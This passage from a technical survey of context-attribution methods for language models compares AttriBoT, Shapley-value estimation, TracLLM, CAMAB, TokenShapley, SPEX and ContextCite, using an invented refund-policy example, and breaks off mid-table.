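AttriBoT saves time by reusing computation from the pass over the full context. In that pass, every attention layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to get information from it. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it, so deleting passage 7 leaves the keys and values of passages 1 to 6 unchanged. AttriBoT stores them and recomputes only what comes after the deleted passage. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the computation about 1.6 times as fast. The scores stay the same apart from small rounding differences.

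To score sentences, AttriBoT first scores each paragraph by deleting it from the context, and keeps only the paragraphs with the highest scores. It then joins these into a shorter context and scores each sentence there in the same way. If it keeps a fifth of ten paragraphs, for example, it scores only the sentences in those two. This relies on a paragraph's effect being close to the sum of its sentences' effects, as it was on HotpotQA.

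The refund example shows how this shortcut can go wrong. If two paragraphs each contain a copy of the old rule, both score 0 in the first round, and AttriBoT may discard both. If it happens to keep just one, that copy scores 0.8 in the shortened context, and the approximation finds a cause that exact leave-one-out misses. In case 2, both paragraphs score 0.8 in the first round. If AttriBoT keeps only one of them, the false answer is already unlikely in the shortened context, and every sentence scores 0.

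**Replacing the large model with a small one.** The large model writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family computes that answer's probability after each deletion. The small model's probabilities only have to rise and fall in a similar way to the large model's, even if it couldn't produce the answer itself. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.

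**Pruning with the small model.** The small model scores every passage, AttriBoT keeps the highest-scored ones, and the large model repeats the deletions on this shortened context. When AttriBoT kept ten sentences per question, pruning with the 8-billion-parameter model retained 85% of the sentences that the large model scored exceptionally high. This takes more compute than using the small model alone, but the final scores come from the model under investigation.

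Liu and colleagues' formulas for compute let us compare the four shortcuts on one example. Suppose a context has ten paragraphs of five sentences each, and that the large model has 70 billion parameters and the small one has 8 billion. The table converts the small model's work into the number of sentences the large model could process with the same compute.

| Method | Sentences processed | Theoretical speed-up |
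|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out | 2,450 | 1 |
| Reusing earlier computation | 1,225 | 2 |
| Scoring paragraphs first, keeping two | 540 | 4.5 |
| Small model only | 280 | 8.8 |
| Pruning with the small model, keeping ten sentences | 370 | 6.6 |

Combining shortcuts multiplies the savings. Using a 1-billion-parameter model, reusing stored keys and values, and starting with paragraphs together reduce the work in this example to the equivalent of about four sentences.

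### How close AttriBoT comes to exact scores

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT on Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with smaller models from the same families. They used about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They scored sentences in SQuAD 2.0 (an average of 50 per question) and HotpotQA (41), and paragraphs in QASPER (38), a dataset of questions about research papers.

The AttriBoT paper compares the method's rankings with exact leave-one-out scores from the large model. A statistical outlier test identifies the passages with exceptionally high exact scores, and mean average precision measures how near the top AttriBoT ranks them. This measure is 1 if the outliers always come first, and it falls as other passages rank above them.

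AttriBoT could run more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out while matching its scores better than earlier methods, including ContextCite, text similarity, gradients and attention weights. At that speed, scoring the context took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer. The exception was on Qwen 72B, where attention weights did unexpectedly well, about 10 points better than on Llama 70B, and AttriBoT did not beat them with comparable compute.

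HotpotQA also has human annotations of the important sentences. An approximation 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out agreed with these annotations only 10% less than the exact method did. This tests support more than causation, because the annotators marked the sentences a reader needs to answer the question, not the ones a particular model used.

The main results measure how well AttriBoT reproduces leave-one-out scores, even where leave-one-out itself fails. For example, if two copies of the old policy both score 0 under exact leave-one-out, neither is an outlier, so the test doesn't penalize AttriBoT for missing them. The researchers chose contexts short enough to make exact scores practical to compute, and questions that the context could answer. They did not test whether AttriBoT finds the source of a false answer.

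Using a small model is riskier when the answer is false. If the large model learned the 90-day rule in training and the small one did not, deleting the old policy page would lower the answer's probability in the small model but not in the large one. The answer would then be wrongly traced to that page. A small model also might not misread a page the way the large one did. Liu and colleagues found that small models from other families, such as Mistral 7B standing in for Llama 70B, gave somewhat less accurate scores. Trinh and colleagues re-tested AttriBoT in 2026 and found that its scores also fell when a model had learned the passages' content in training.

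*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) examines whether the substitute must behave like the original. The experiment tries to find the text that led to an action by an agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools. Across five combinations of models, substitutes that more often chose the same action as the original did not consistently give better attributions, either with leave-one-out or with the paper's proposed method. With the proposed method, two Granite models ranked the correct sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did when it analysed its own actions, although the Granite models reproduced far fewer of those actions. But sources counted as correct if they matched external annotations, so a substitute can do well on this measure without reproducing the original model's leave-one-out scores.

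### Estimating the scores from fewer passes

Liaw and colleagues reduce the number of passes without a second model. Their masking method allows partial deletion, with a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that sets how fully passage $i$ is deleted and $\chi_j = 1 - w_i$ for each of its tokens. The answer's log-probability is then a smooth function $\phi(w)$. It equals $\phi(0)$ for the full context and $\phi(e_i)$ when only passage $i$ is fully deleted, so the leave-one-out score on the log scale is $\phi(0) - \phi(e_i)$.

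The method approximates this function by a Taylor series around the full context. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the first-order term for all passages at once. This term measures the effect of fading a passage very slightly, which can differ greatly from the effect of deleting it. The method estimates the higher-order terms by randomly changing all the weights together. It then deletes the few passages whose estimates are likely to be least accurate, to measure their effects directly.

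If the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call stability, the number of model evaluations for an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of evaluations does not depend on how many passages the context contains. It is provably the minimum, up to a constant factor, for any method with the same kind of access to the function. However, each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass because it includes higher derivatives.

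The practical evidence so far comes from one prompt with 12 passages, given to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Deleting the seventh passage, which contained the answer, lowered the log-probability most. The paper computes that passage's score exactly and estimates only the other eleven, for which the estimated terms shrank over the four orders examined. It describes the experiments as "extremely minimal" and notes that with only 12 passages, deleting each one directly may be faster.

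## Averaging a passage's effect over many combinations

Leave-one-out tests a passage while all the others are in the context, and the single-passage score tests it while none of them are. A passage responsible for the answer can have no effect in either test, like the two 45-day passages that only matter together with the rule about members. The Shapley value also takes into account the passage's effect when only some of the others are present. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In context attribution, the players are the passages and the winnings are the rise in the answer's probability.

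### The average over all orderings

Suppose we shuffle the $n$ passages, start with an empty context and add them one at a time. The change in the answer's probability when a passage goes in is its marginal effect in that ordering. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal effects over all $n!$ orderings. Wang and colleagues write this as a sum over every set $S$ of passages that could come before $s_i$:

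$$\phi(s_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{s_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \,\big[\, v(S \cup \{s_i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

The bracket is the marginal effect of adding $s_i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the passages in $S$ come before $s_i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the passages before it and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

In case 1 of the refund example, adding the first copy of the old rule raises the false answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and adding later copies has no effect. Each of $m$ copies comes first in $1/m$ of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of $0.8/m$. In case 2, the rise comes when the second of the two passages is added. Each is added after the other in half of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

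| Passage | Leave-one-out score | Rise from an empty context | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, each of two copies | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Case 1, each of five copies | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Case 2, each of the two passages | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Two 45-day passages and one on members: each 45-day passage | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| The same context: the passage on members | 0.8 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Case 3, any passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

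The three relevant passages in the mixed context can be added in six orders. Adding a given 45-day passage changes the answer in only one of them, where it comes after the passage on members and before the other 45-day passage. That one order is enough to give the passage a score above zero.

### Whether an investigation needs fairness

Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total meets all four of these conditions:

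- The scores add up to the total effect, $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Two passages that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- A passage that has no effect in any combination scores 0.
- If the measured quantity is a sum, a passage's score is the sum of its scores for the parts. Since an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, scores for single tokens add up to the score for the whole answer.

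These conditions suit a scheme for crediting sources, such as *MaxShapley*, where it seems reasonable for five sources with the same fact to share one reward. That reason for sharing doesn't apply when someone is investigating a false answer. The investigator does benefit from unrelated passages scoring 0 and identical copies scoring equally. But because the scores must add up to 0.8, each further copy of the old rule lowers the scores of the rest. With 20 copies, each scores 0.04, less than an incidental passage that always raises the probability by 0.05. A falsehood is therefore harder to trace to any one passage when the collection repeats it often.

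The shop also can't tell from Shapley values how many passages to delete. Two copies of the old rule score 0.4 each, and so do the two passages that combine. The shop must delete both copies of the rule, but only one of the passages that combine.

### Estimating the value from random orderings

The exact formula requires the answer's probability for every subset of the context, which takes more than a million model runs for 20 passages. The usual shortcut is to draw a few random orderings of the passages and average each passage's marginal effect over them. One ordering of 20 passages takes 20 runs, plus one run with an empty context that all orderings share. The context grows from one passage to 20 over those 20 runs, so the model processes 210 passages per ordering. Twenty orderings come to 4,200 passages, compared with 380 for leave-one-out.

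The marginal effects in each ordering add up to exactly the total effect, so the estimates do too, even with very few orderings. But the estimates for individual passages can still be far off. If there are five copies of the old rule, each has a one-in-five chance of coming first in an ordering. With five orderings, a given copy has a 33% chance of never coming first, and it then scores 0, like an unrelated page. That chance falls to 11% with ten orderings and about 1% with twenty.

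### How TracLLM searches a long context

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to make such scores affordable for contexts of hundreds of passages. The user chooses $K$, the number of passages to return, which is 5 by default. TracLLM then proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the context in half, splits the halves again, and continues until there are more than $K$ groups.
2. It scores each group as if the group were a single passage, with Shapley values or another method.
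3. It keeps the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It halves each remaining group that has more than one passage, and returns to the scoring step. It stops when all $K$ remaining groups are single passages.

With 200 passages and $K = 5$, for example, the first scoring round has 8 groups of 25 passages. TracLLM keeps 125 passages and splits them into ten groups of 12 or 13. After at most six scoring rounds, five single passages remain. For each ordering, the model reads about 2,200 passages across all rounds, compared with 20,100 for Shapley estimation on the 200 separate passages.

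The measured saving was similar in size. On questions about stories that averaged 18,400 words and were split into 100-word passages, Shapley estimation with 20 orderings took more than 70 minutes per answer, while TracLLM took about 11. In a test on just one 40,000-word context, Shapley estimation took 18 times as long as TracLLM.

The search's results depend on how it scores groups. If two groups each contain a copy of the old rule, leave-one-out scores both groups 0, and TracLLM may discard them. AttriBoT has the same problem with repeated paragraphs. With exact Shapley values, both groups score 0.4 and TracLLM keeps them.

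### Keeping only the largest effects

TracLLM also changes the average, using only the largest fifth of a group's marginal effects. Wang and colleagues argue that most orderings provide little information about a given passage. In their example of Alice, Bob and Charlie, the second statement raises the answer's probability only when the first is already in the context, so including the other orderings lowers the average.

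With five copies of the old rule, each copy comes first in a fifth of all orderings. The largest fifth of its marginal effects are all rises of 0.8, so its score goes from 0.16 back to 0.8. The five scores now add up to 4.0, so they no longer meet the condition that they share the total effect. In case 2, each passage makes the difference in half of the orderings and also scores 0.8. With ten copies, only half of each copy's largest fifth are rises of 0.8, so each scores 0.4. In one test with five planted passages per question, averaging only the largest effects raised the precision and recall of TracLLM's Shapley version from 0.78 to as much as 0.90.

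With the default 20 orderings, the largest fifth contains only four values. A copy that happens to come first in three orderings instead of four scores 0.6. Selecting the largest values also favours passages with erratic effects. If an unrelated passage's marginal effects follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest fifth of them averages about 0.07. A passage that usually makes the false answer less likely could also get a positive score from the few orderings in which it doesn't.

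Finally, TracLLM runs the whole search three times, once each with single-passage scores, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values. It doubles the leave-one-out scores and sets a passage's score to 0 in any search that didn't return it. A passage's final score is the highest of the three, so it needs to stand out by only one measure.

The drawback appears in Case 3, where every passage has a single-passage score of 0.9. The five passages that the single-passage search returns therefore all get a final score of 0.9, even though every leave-one-out and Shapley value is 0. Wang and colleagues suggest also computing the answer's probability without any context and treating a high value as a sign that the model's own knowledge contributed.

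### What TracLLM guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM always returns every responsible passage under these assumptions:

- Either any one of the responsible passages is enough to produce the answer, or the model needs all of them. These are the patterns of cases 1 and 2.
- The value of a context is 1 if the model gives exactly that answer and 0 if it gives any other.
- $K$ is at least as large as the number of responsible passages.
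- TracLLM scores groups with exact Shapley values, computed over all orderings.

The proof goes through the search round by round. A group without a responsible passage never changes the answer, so its Shapley value is 0. A group with a responsible passage has a value above 0 because adding it changes the answer in at least one order. If any one responsible passage is enough, the group changes the answer when it is added first. If the model needs all of them, the group changes the answer when it is added last. At most $K$ groups can contain a responsible passage, so they are all among the $K$ groups that TracLLM keeps in each round.

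Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker would struggle to plant text that both controls the answer and escapes the search. This conclusion depends on their assumptions. In practice, TracLLM samples orderings, so a responsible group can receive a score of 0. An investigator also doesn't know how many passages are responsible. If there are more than $K$, Wang and colleagues repeatedly delete the $K$ passages found and rerun TracLLM until the answer changes. In a test with ten planted passages, this took 2.11 runs on average. If there are fewer than $K$, the list still has $K$ entries, so with one responsible passage and $K = 5$, four of the listed passages had no part in the answer.

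The guarantee can also fail when a context mixes the two patterns. Suppose it contains the old 90-day page, the passage with the 45-day window and the passage that doubles that window for members. The old page alone produces the false answer, and so do the other two together. If the old page and the passage on members fall into the same group, that group produces the answer on its own. The group with the 45-day passage then has no effect in any ordering, scores 0 and may drop out. The shop would delete the old page and still get the same false answer from the two remaining passages.

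### Choosing which combinations to test

Random sampling uses many model runs on combinations that provide little information. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* instead uses the results so far to choose the next combination. The term "multi-armed bandit" comes from the problem of a gambler trying to find the best of several slot machines with limited money. The gambler must divide the money between machines that have paid well and machines whose payouts are still uncertain.

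CAMAB assumes that the answer's average log-probability per token is roughly a baseline plus a weight $w_j$ for each passage in the context. It starts with a wide normal distribution for each weight. In each round, it draws one value per weight and builds a context from the passages whose drawn values are positive. It then runs the model and updates the distributions. A passage with an uncertain weight is included in some rounds and left out of others, which provides the data to estimate that weight. After the last round, the means of the distributions are the attribution scores.

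The paper compares CAMAB with Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values from random subsets. The table shows how far the answer's average log-probability per token falls when the three highest-scored sentences are deleted, so a larger drop is better. The results are for sentences in HotpotQA with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model runs | CAMAB | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
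| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

CAMAB has a large lead when there are few runs, but it stops improving at about 60, and Kernel SHAP overtakes it at 100. The conference version's abstract claims up to 30% fewer model runs. The paper acknowledges that CAMAB can settle on a poor solution and that broader sampling may do better when there are enough runs. Repeated passages could lead to a poor solution because, once CAMAB's estimates show with high confidence that one copy of the old rule matters, it includes that copy in nearly every context it tests, and those tests can't measure what the other copy does.

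The paper also claims that CAMAB captures interactions between passages in its precision matrix, the table of numbers that describes how certain the weights are. However, the matrix update records only which passages were in the context together. The measured probabilities affect the matrix only by influencing which contexts are chosen later. The claim needs more support because the evidence is a single question, run for 200 rounds.

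### Exact values for a simpler quantity

Another way to save model runs is to compute exact Shapley values for something simpler than the model's answer probability. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour vote. It stores a vector for each token in the context, representing the words before that token. To explain a token in the answer, it computes the vector for the question and the answer up to that point, then finds the most similar stored vectors. A set of context tokens has a value of 1 if the nearest ones in the set predict the answer's token, and 0 otherwise. The method can compute all Shapley values for this vote exactly, in a number of steps that grows with the square of the context's length. With a single neighbour, the setting in all the paper's experiments, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the length.

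TokenShapley scores single words, such as the "90" in "90 days". On QuoteSum, a dataset where people marked the source passage of each short answer, it found the right passage 92.5% of the time with a Llama model, compared with 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal vectors. But on news summaries, deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the summary's log-probability by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of deletions (64 in this test).

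The nearest-neighbour vote requires the answer's token to appear in the context. In case 2, neither "the standard window is 45 days" nor "members get double" contains "90", so no token can receive credit for it. In case 3, an old policy page can receive full credit even though the model would have given the same answer without it. TokenShapley is therefore more like a search for matching text than a measure of what caused the answer.

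*MaxShapley* scores each source once on how well it supports each key point of the answer, and values a set of sources by its best score on each point. The Shapley values can then be computed by sorting the scores. If one source supports a point with a score of 1 and another with 0.6, they split the 0.6 that both provide and the stronger source also gets the remaining 0.4, so their values are 0.7 and 0.3. For $m$ sources, this takes on the order of $m \log m$ steps per key point and no further model runs. But the scores measure support, so a policy page that the model misread would presumably get no credit.

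Overlap between passages can also reduce the number of evaluations needed to estimate ordinary Shapley values. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* notes that documents retrieved for one question tend to share content, so treating them as independent is unrealistic. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses this overlap in Cluster Shapley, a method that groups documents with similar meanings. It reached a given accuracy with significantly fewer evaluations than three standard approximations, including random orderings and Kernel SHAP. The paper also compared simpler rules with the Shapley values and found that equal shares were off by more than 150% on average, and shares based on relevance by more than 30%. Grouping also helps an investigation because two copies of the old policy, treated as one unit, have a value of 0.8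 instead of 0.4 each.

### Scores for groups of passages

A separate score for how passages act together can distinguish two copies from two passages that combine. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, compute such scores with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the measured value of every possible context as a sum of weights, one for each group of passages:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k)$$

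Here $m$ records which passages are in the context, $k$ stands for a group of passages, and $F(k)$ is the group's weight. The weight is added if an even number of the group's passages are in the context and subtracted if the number is odd. The table shows the calculation for the refund example with two relevant passages, A and B, where $f$ is the answer's probability.

| Group | Weight for two copies of the old rule | Weight for two passages that combine |
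|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| A and B | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The weights for A and B alone are the same in both columns. Because of the sign rule, a weight of −0.2 means adding the passage raises the probability by 0.4 on average. Only the pair's weight differs. It is negative when the passages can replace each other, so the shop must delete both, and positive when both are required, so deleting one is enough.

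A context of $n$ passages has $2^n$ weights, far too many to compute one by one. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero. It removes passages in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, which lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. Each measurement combines many weights. When only one of these weights is large, the changes in its sign across related patterns identify the passages in its group.

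With this approach, Kang and colleagues predicted a model's output under random removals up to 20% more accurately than with methods that score each part of the input separately. In a HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the most important group of three was the same three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations are a plain list. They can confirm which sentences matter, but not how the sentences work together, which SPEX also identifies.

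The method takes about $C \cdot 2^b \cdot t \cdot \log n$ model runs for a context of $n$ sentences. With the paper's settings of $C = 3$, $b = 8$ and $t = 5$, a context of 128 sentences needs roughly 27,000 runs. A successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to reduce this number, but even a tenth of it would be about 2,700 runs for one answer.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when many weights matter, as happens when passages are repeated. Two copies of the old rule give three groups, each with a weight of −0.2. Five copies give 31 groups, each with a weight of −0.025, and ten give 1,023 groups with weights smaller than 0.001 in size, which would be hard to tell from noise.

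## Learning a simple model of the deletions: ContextCite

SPEX needs thousands of model runs because it searches for passages that act together. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, needs as few as 32 because it assumes that passages mostly act separately. It deletes about half of the passages at random, measures how likely the model still is to give the original answer, and repeats this with new random selections. It then fits a surrogate model to the results, a simple formula that predicts the answer's probability from which passages are present. The formula has one weight per passage, and these weights are the attribution scores.

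### The algorithm

For a context of $d$ passages, let $x$ be a list of $d$ zeros and ones, where $x_i = 1$ means that passage $i$ is present and $x_i = 0$ means that it is absent. Let $g(x)$ be the logit of the original answer's probability in that context. ContextCite then works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin for each passage and delete the passages that come up tails.
2. Run the model on the remaining passages and the question, and compute the probability of the original answer by teacher forcing.
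3. Store the logit of this probability together with $x$.
4. Repeat the first three steps for $N$ random selections, with $N$ at least 32.
5. Fit the formula below to the stored results with LASSO, a regression method that sets most weights to zero.
6. Read the weight $w_i$ as the score of passage $i$.

$$\hat{g}(x) = b + w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

The constant $b$ is the predicted logit for an empty context, and $w_i$ is the predicted rise when passage $i$ is added to the context. A rise in the logit multiplies the odds of the answer, so a passage with a weight of 2.20 makes the odds nine times as high. A passage that makes the answer less likely, such as the current policy page in the refund example, should get a negative weight.

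LASSO, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1990s, chooses $b$ and the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big( g(x^{(j)}) - \hat{g}(x^{(j)}) \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes the total size of the weights, so a passage gets a nonzero weight only if that reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Cohen-Wang and colleagues always set $\lambda$ to 0.01. When each passage is absent half the time, this value pulls every weight about 0.04 towards zero, and weights smaller than that become exactly zero. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, would give nearly every passage some weight because of chance patterns in the data.

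### Why the formula is linear, and why it uses the logit

A linear formula assumes that a passage adds the same amount whatever else is in the context. Suppose the answer has probability 0.1 with an empty context, and each of two passages alone raises it to 0.6. Adding the two increases in probability gives 1.1 for both passages together, which is impossible, whereas adding the increases in logits gives a probability of 0.95.

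The main advantage of a linear formula is that its weights can serve directly as scores, and the evidence for its accuracy is empirical. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a Llama model described the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and deleting both lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects. A formula fitted to just 32 random deletions predicted the results well. They also found that formulas fitted to 256 deletions were broadly accurate on randomly chosen examples from three datasets.

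Some inputs break the assumption. Kang and colleagues use the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" cancel each other. Deleting "never" turns the praise into a complaint, so the effect of either word depends on whether the other is there. This dependence is probably rarer between passages than between words, but it occurs when passages repeat or complete each other.

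### Why 32 deletions can be enough

Fitting $d$ weights and a constant normally takes at least $d + 1$ results. With 98 sentences and only 32 results, infinitely many linear formulas fit the data perfectly, and most are useless for predicting the effects of further deletions. ContextCite solves this by assuming that only a few passages matter.

The earlier count of relevant sentences, those whose deletion changed a statement's probability at least twofold, supports this assumption. In 95% of cases, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found at most 11 relevant sentences for a statement in a news summary and at most 6 for a statement answering a question from Natural Questions, where contexts averaged 103 sentences. They also found that LASSO needed fewer deletions for fitting than ordinary least squares did to predict the results of new deletions accurately.

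If $k$ passages matter out of $d$, the number of deletions that LASSO needs is of the order of

$$k \log d$$

The researchers take this result from Martin Wainwright's textbook on high-dimensional statistics. A context with a single relevant passage shows where the logarithm comes from. Over 32 runs, the answer's logit is high whenever that passage is present and low whenever it is absent. An unrelated passage could be mistaken for the relevant one only if the coin tosses had put it in exactly the same runs, which has a 1 in $2^{32}$ chance, or about 1 in 4 billion. Each additional run halves this chance, so doubling the number of unrelated passages requires only about one more run to keep the risk of confusion the same. When several passages matter, their effects overlap in the data, so the number of runs also grows with $k$.

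Going from 100 to 200 passages raises $k \log d$ by only 15%, while going from five relevant passages to ten doubles it. The result describes only growth, so the figure of 32 comes from experiments. The result also requires the true relationship to be close to linear.

Independent coin tosses are important for this argument. If two passages were always deleted together, no amount of data could separate their effects. With independent tosses, the other passages are equally common in the runs with and without passage $i$, so their effects average out. Without the penalty and with a very large number of deletions, the weight approaches

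$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[\,g(x) \mid x_i = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,g(x) \mid x_i = 0\,]$$

which is the average logit with the passage minus the average logit without it. This is the passage's marginal effect averaged over all combinations of the other passages, with every combination counting equally. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value averages the same marginal effects but gives each size of combination the same total weight, so nearly empty and nearly full contexts count for much more. Most random halves of a long context contain close to half of the passages, and ContextCite's scores mainly describe what a passage does in such contexts.

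### LIME, Kernel SHAP and datamodels

ContextCite adapts LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016 to explain why a classifier gave a certain output for a certain input. LIME sets random features of the input to zero, records how the classifier's score changes, and fits a sparse linear formula with LASSO. It gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original, so the formula describes the effect of small changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe ContextCite as roughly an extension of LIME to generated text, with all altered inputs weighted equally.

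The equal weighting helps when passages repeat each other. A context that resembles the original keeps most of the passages, so deleting one copy of the old refund policy nearly always leaves the other. The more a method concentrates on such contexts, the more it behaves like leave-one-out, which scores both copies at zero.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, is LIME with a weighting that makes the fitted weights equal to Shapley values. A context with $s$ of the $d$ passages counts with weight

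$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s} \, s \, (d-s)}$$

With 20 passages, a context missing one passage gets almost 49,000 times the weight of one missing ten. The weight is infinite for the full and empty contexts because its denominator is zero, so the formula has to match both exactly. Shapley values therefore add up to the total effect, but ContextCite's weights don't have to.

The researchers compared the two methods with the same numbers of deletions. Deleting the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the probability of the original answer more than deleting Kernel SHAP's choices did, and the gap was largest when there were few deletions. *ProxySPEX* cites a similar result from the SPEX experiments, where predictions from Shapley values had an $R^2$ below zero. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain, and a negative value means that always predicting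 the average would have been more accurate. This second comparison favours LASSO, because LASSO fits its weights to the same kind of random deletions as the test uses, while Shapley values measure something else.

The method most similar to ContextCite is the datamodel, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022 to trace a prediction to training examples. It also fits a sparse linear formula to the results of random deletions, but each deletion removes a fixed share of the training set. Getting each result therefore requires training a new model, while ContextCite needs only a forward pass.

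### Two ways to grade the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution scores with two measures that later papers have adopted. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when one deletes the $k$ highest-scored passages together. If $T_k$ is the set of these passages, then

$$\text{top-}k \text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus T_k, Q)$$

A larger drop means that the answer depends more on the passages the method ranked highest. With two copies of the old refund policy, the best possible top-1 drop is 0, because the other copy remains, and the best top-2 drop is 2.20. With five copies, a method that ranks four of them highest gets a top-4 drop of 0, the same as a method that ranks four pages on delivery times highest.

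The linear datamodeling score (LDS) takes all the scores into account. One makes a new set of random deletions $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(m)}$ and measures the answer's probability $f(x^{(j)})$ in each. The prediction for each is the sum of the scores of the passages still present. The LDS is the rank correlation between the measurements and the predictions:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho \Big( \{ f(x^{(j)}) \}_{j=1}^{m}, \; \Big\{ \sum_i w_i x_i^{(j)} \Big\}_{j=1}^{m} \Big)$$

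Here $\rho$ is Spearman's coefficient. It is 1 if the predictions put the deletions in the right order, around 0 if they are no better than chance, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. It compares only the two orderings, so the LDS is the same for probabilities and logits. Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023 for training-data attribution.

### The 2024 evaluation

The main experiments cover three datasets, with up to 1,000 random examples from each:

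| Dataset | Task | Average number of sentences in the context |
|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Answer a question from a whole Wikipedia article | 166 |
| HotpotQA | Answer a question by combining several short documents | 42 |
| CNN DailyMail | Summarise a news article in up to three sentences | 32 |

Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, wrote the answers. The researchers split each answer into sentences, computed scores for each sentence separately and averaged the results. They ran ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 deletions and measured the top-$k$ drop for $k$ of 1, 3 and 5, as well as the LDS. They compared it with four other methods:

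- leave-one-out scores
- attention weights, averaged over the whole network
- the size of the gradient at each sentence's tokens
- the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the answer

With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or outperformed all four methods on every dataset and with both models, and more deletions could improve it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The results also held for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, for search questions from the MS MARCO dataset, and in a smaller test with Llama-3-70B.

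Leave-one-out is the most informative comparison. No method can beat it for $k = 1$, because it deletes each sentence in turn and picks the one whose deletion causes the largest drop. On TyDi QA this takes 166 runs on average, about five times as many as ContextCite used. For larger $k$, leave-one-out may not be the best method, because the sentences with the largest individual effects may not have the largest combined effect.

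The LDS favours ContextCite because ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions that follow the same rule as those in the test. Its high scores still show that a linear formula predicts the effects of such deletions well for ordinary questions and summaries. The results are averages over whole datasets, so we can't tell from them how often the formula fails on contexts with many repeated passages.

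In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested the approach again on the newer Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets. Their own faster method did about as well as a linear formula fitted to enough deletions, which they treated as the standard to reach. So the 2024 result does not depend on one generation of models. The test was not fully independent, though, because all three researchers had also worked on ContextCite or SelfCite.

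Liu and colleagues judged ContextCite by its agreement with exact leave-one-out scores, and AttriBoT did better relative to the compute it used. But ContextCite estimates an average effect over many contexts, while leave-one-out measures the effect of a single deletion, so a difference between them is not necessarily an error. When passages repeat each other, the difference is an advantage for ContextCite.

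### What repetition does to the weights

The refund example shows how large this advantage is and where it ends. The numbers that follow are arithmetic on that invented example, and no experiment stands behind them. In case 1, the answer's logit is 2.20 if at least one of $m$ copies of the old rule is present and −2.20 otherwise, a gap of 4.39. Adding a copy changes the logit only when all $m - 1$ other copies are absent, which happens in one of every $2^{m-1}$ combinations. The ideal weight of each copy, before the penalty, is therefore

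$$w = \frac{4.39}{2^{\,m-1}}$$

| Copies | Ideal weight of each | Shapley value of each, on the logit scale | Share of random contexts without any copy | Chance that 32 random contexts all contain a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 1 in 2 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1 in 4 | 0.01% |
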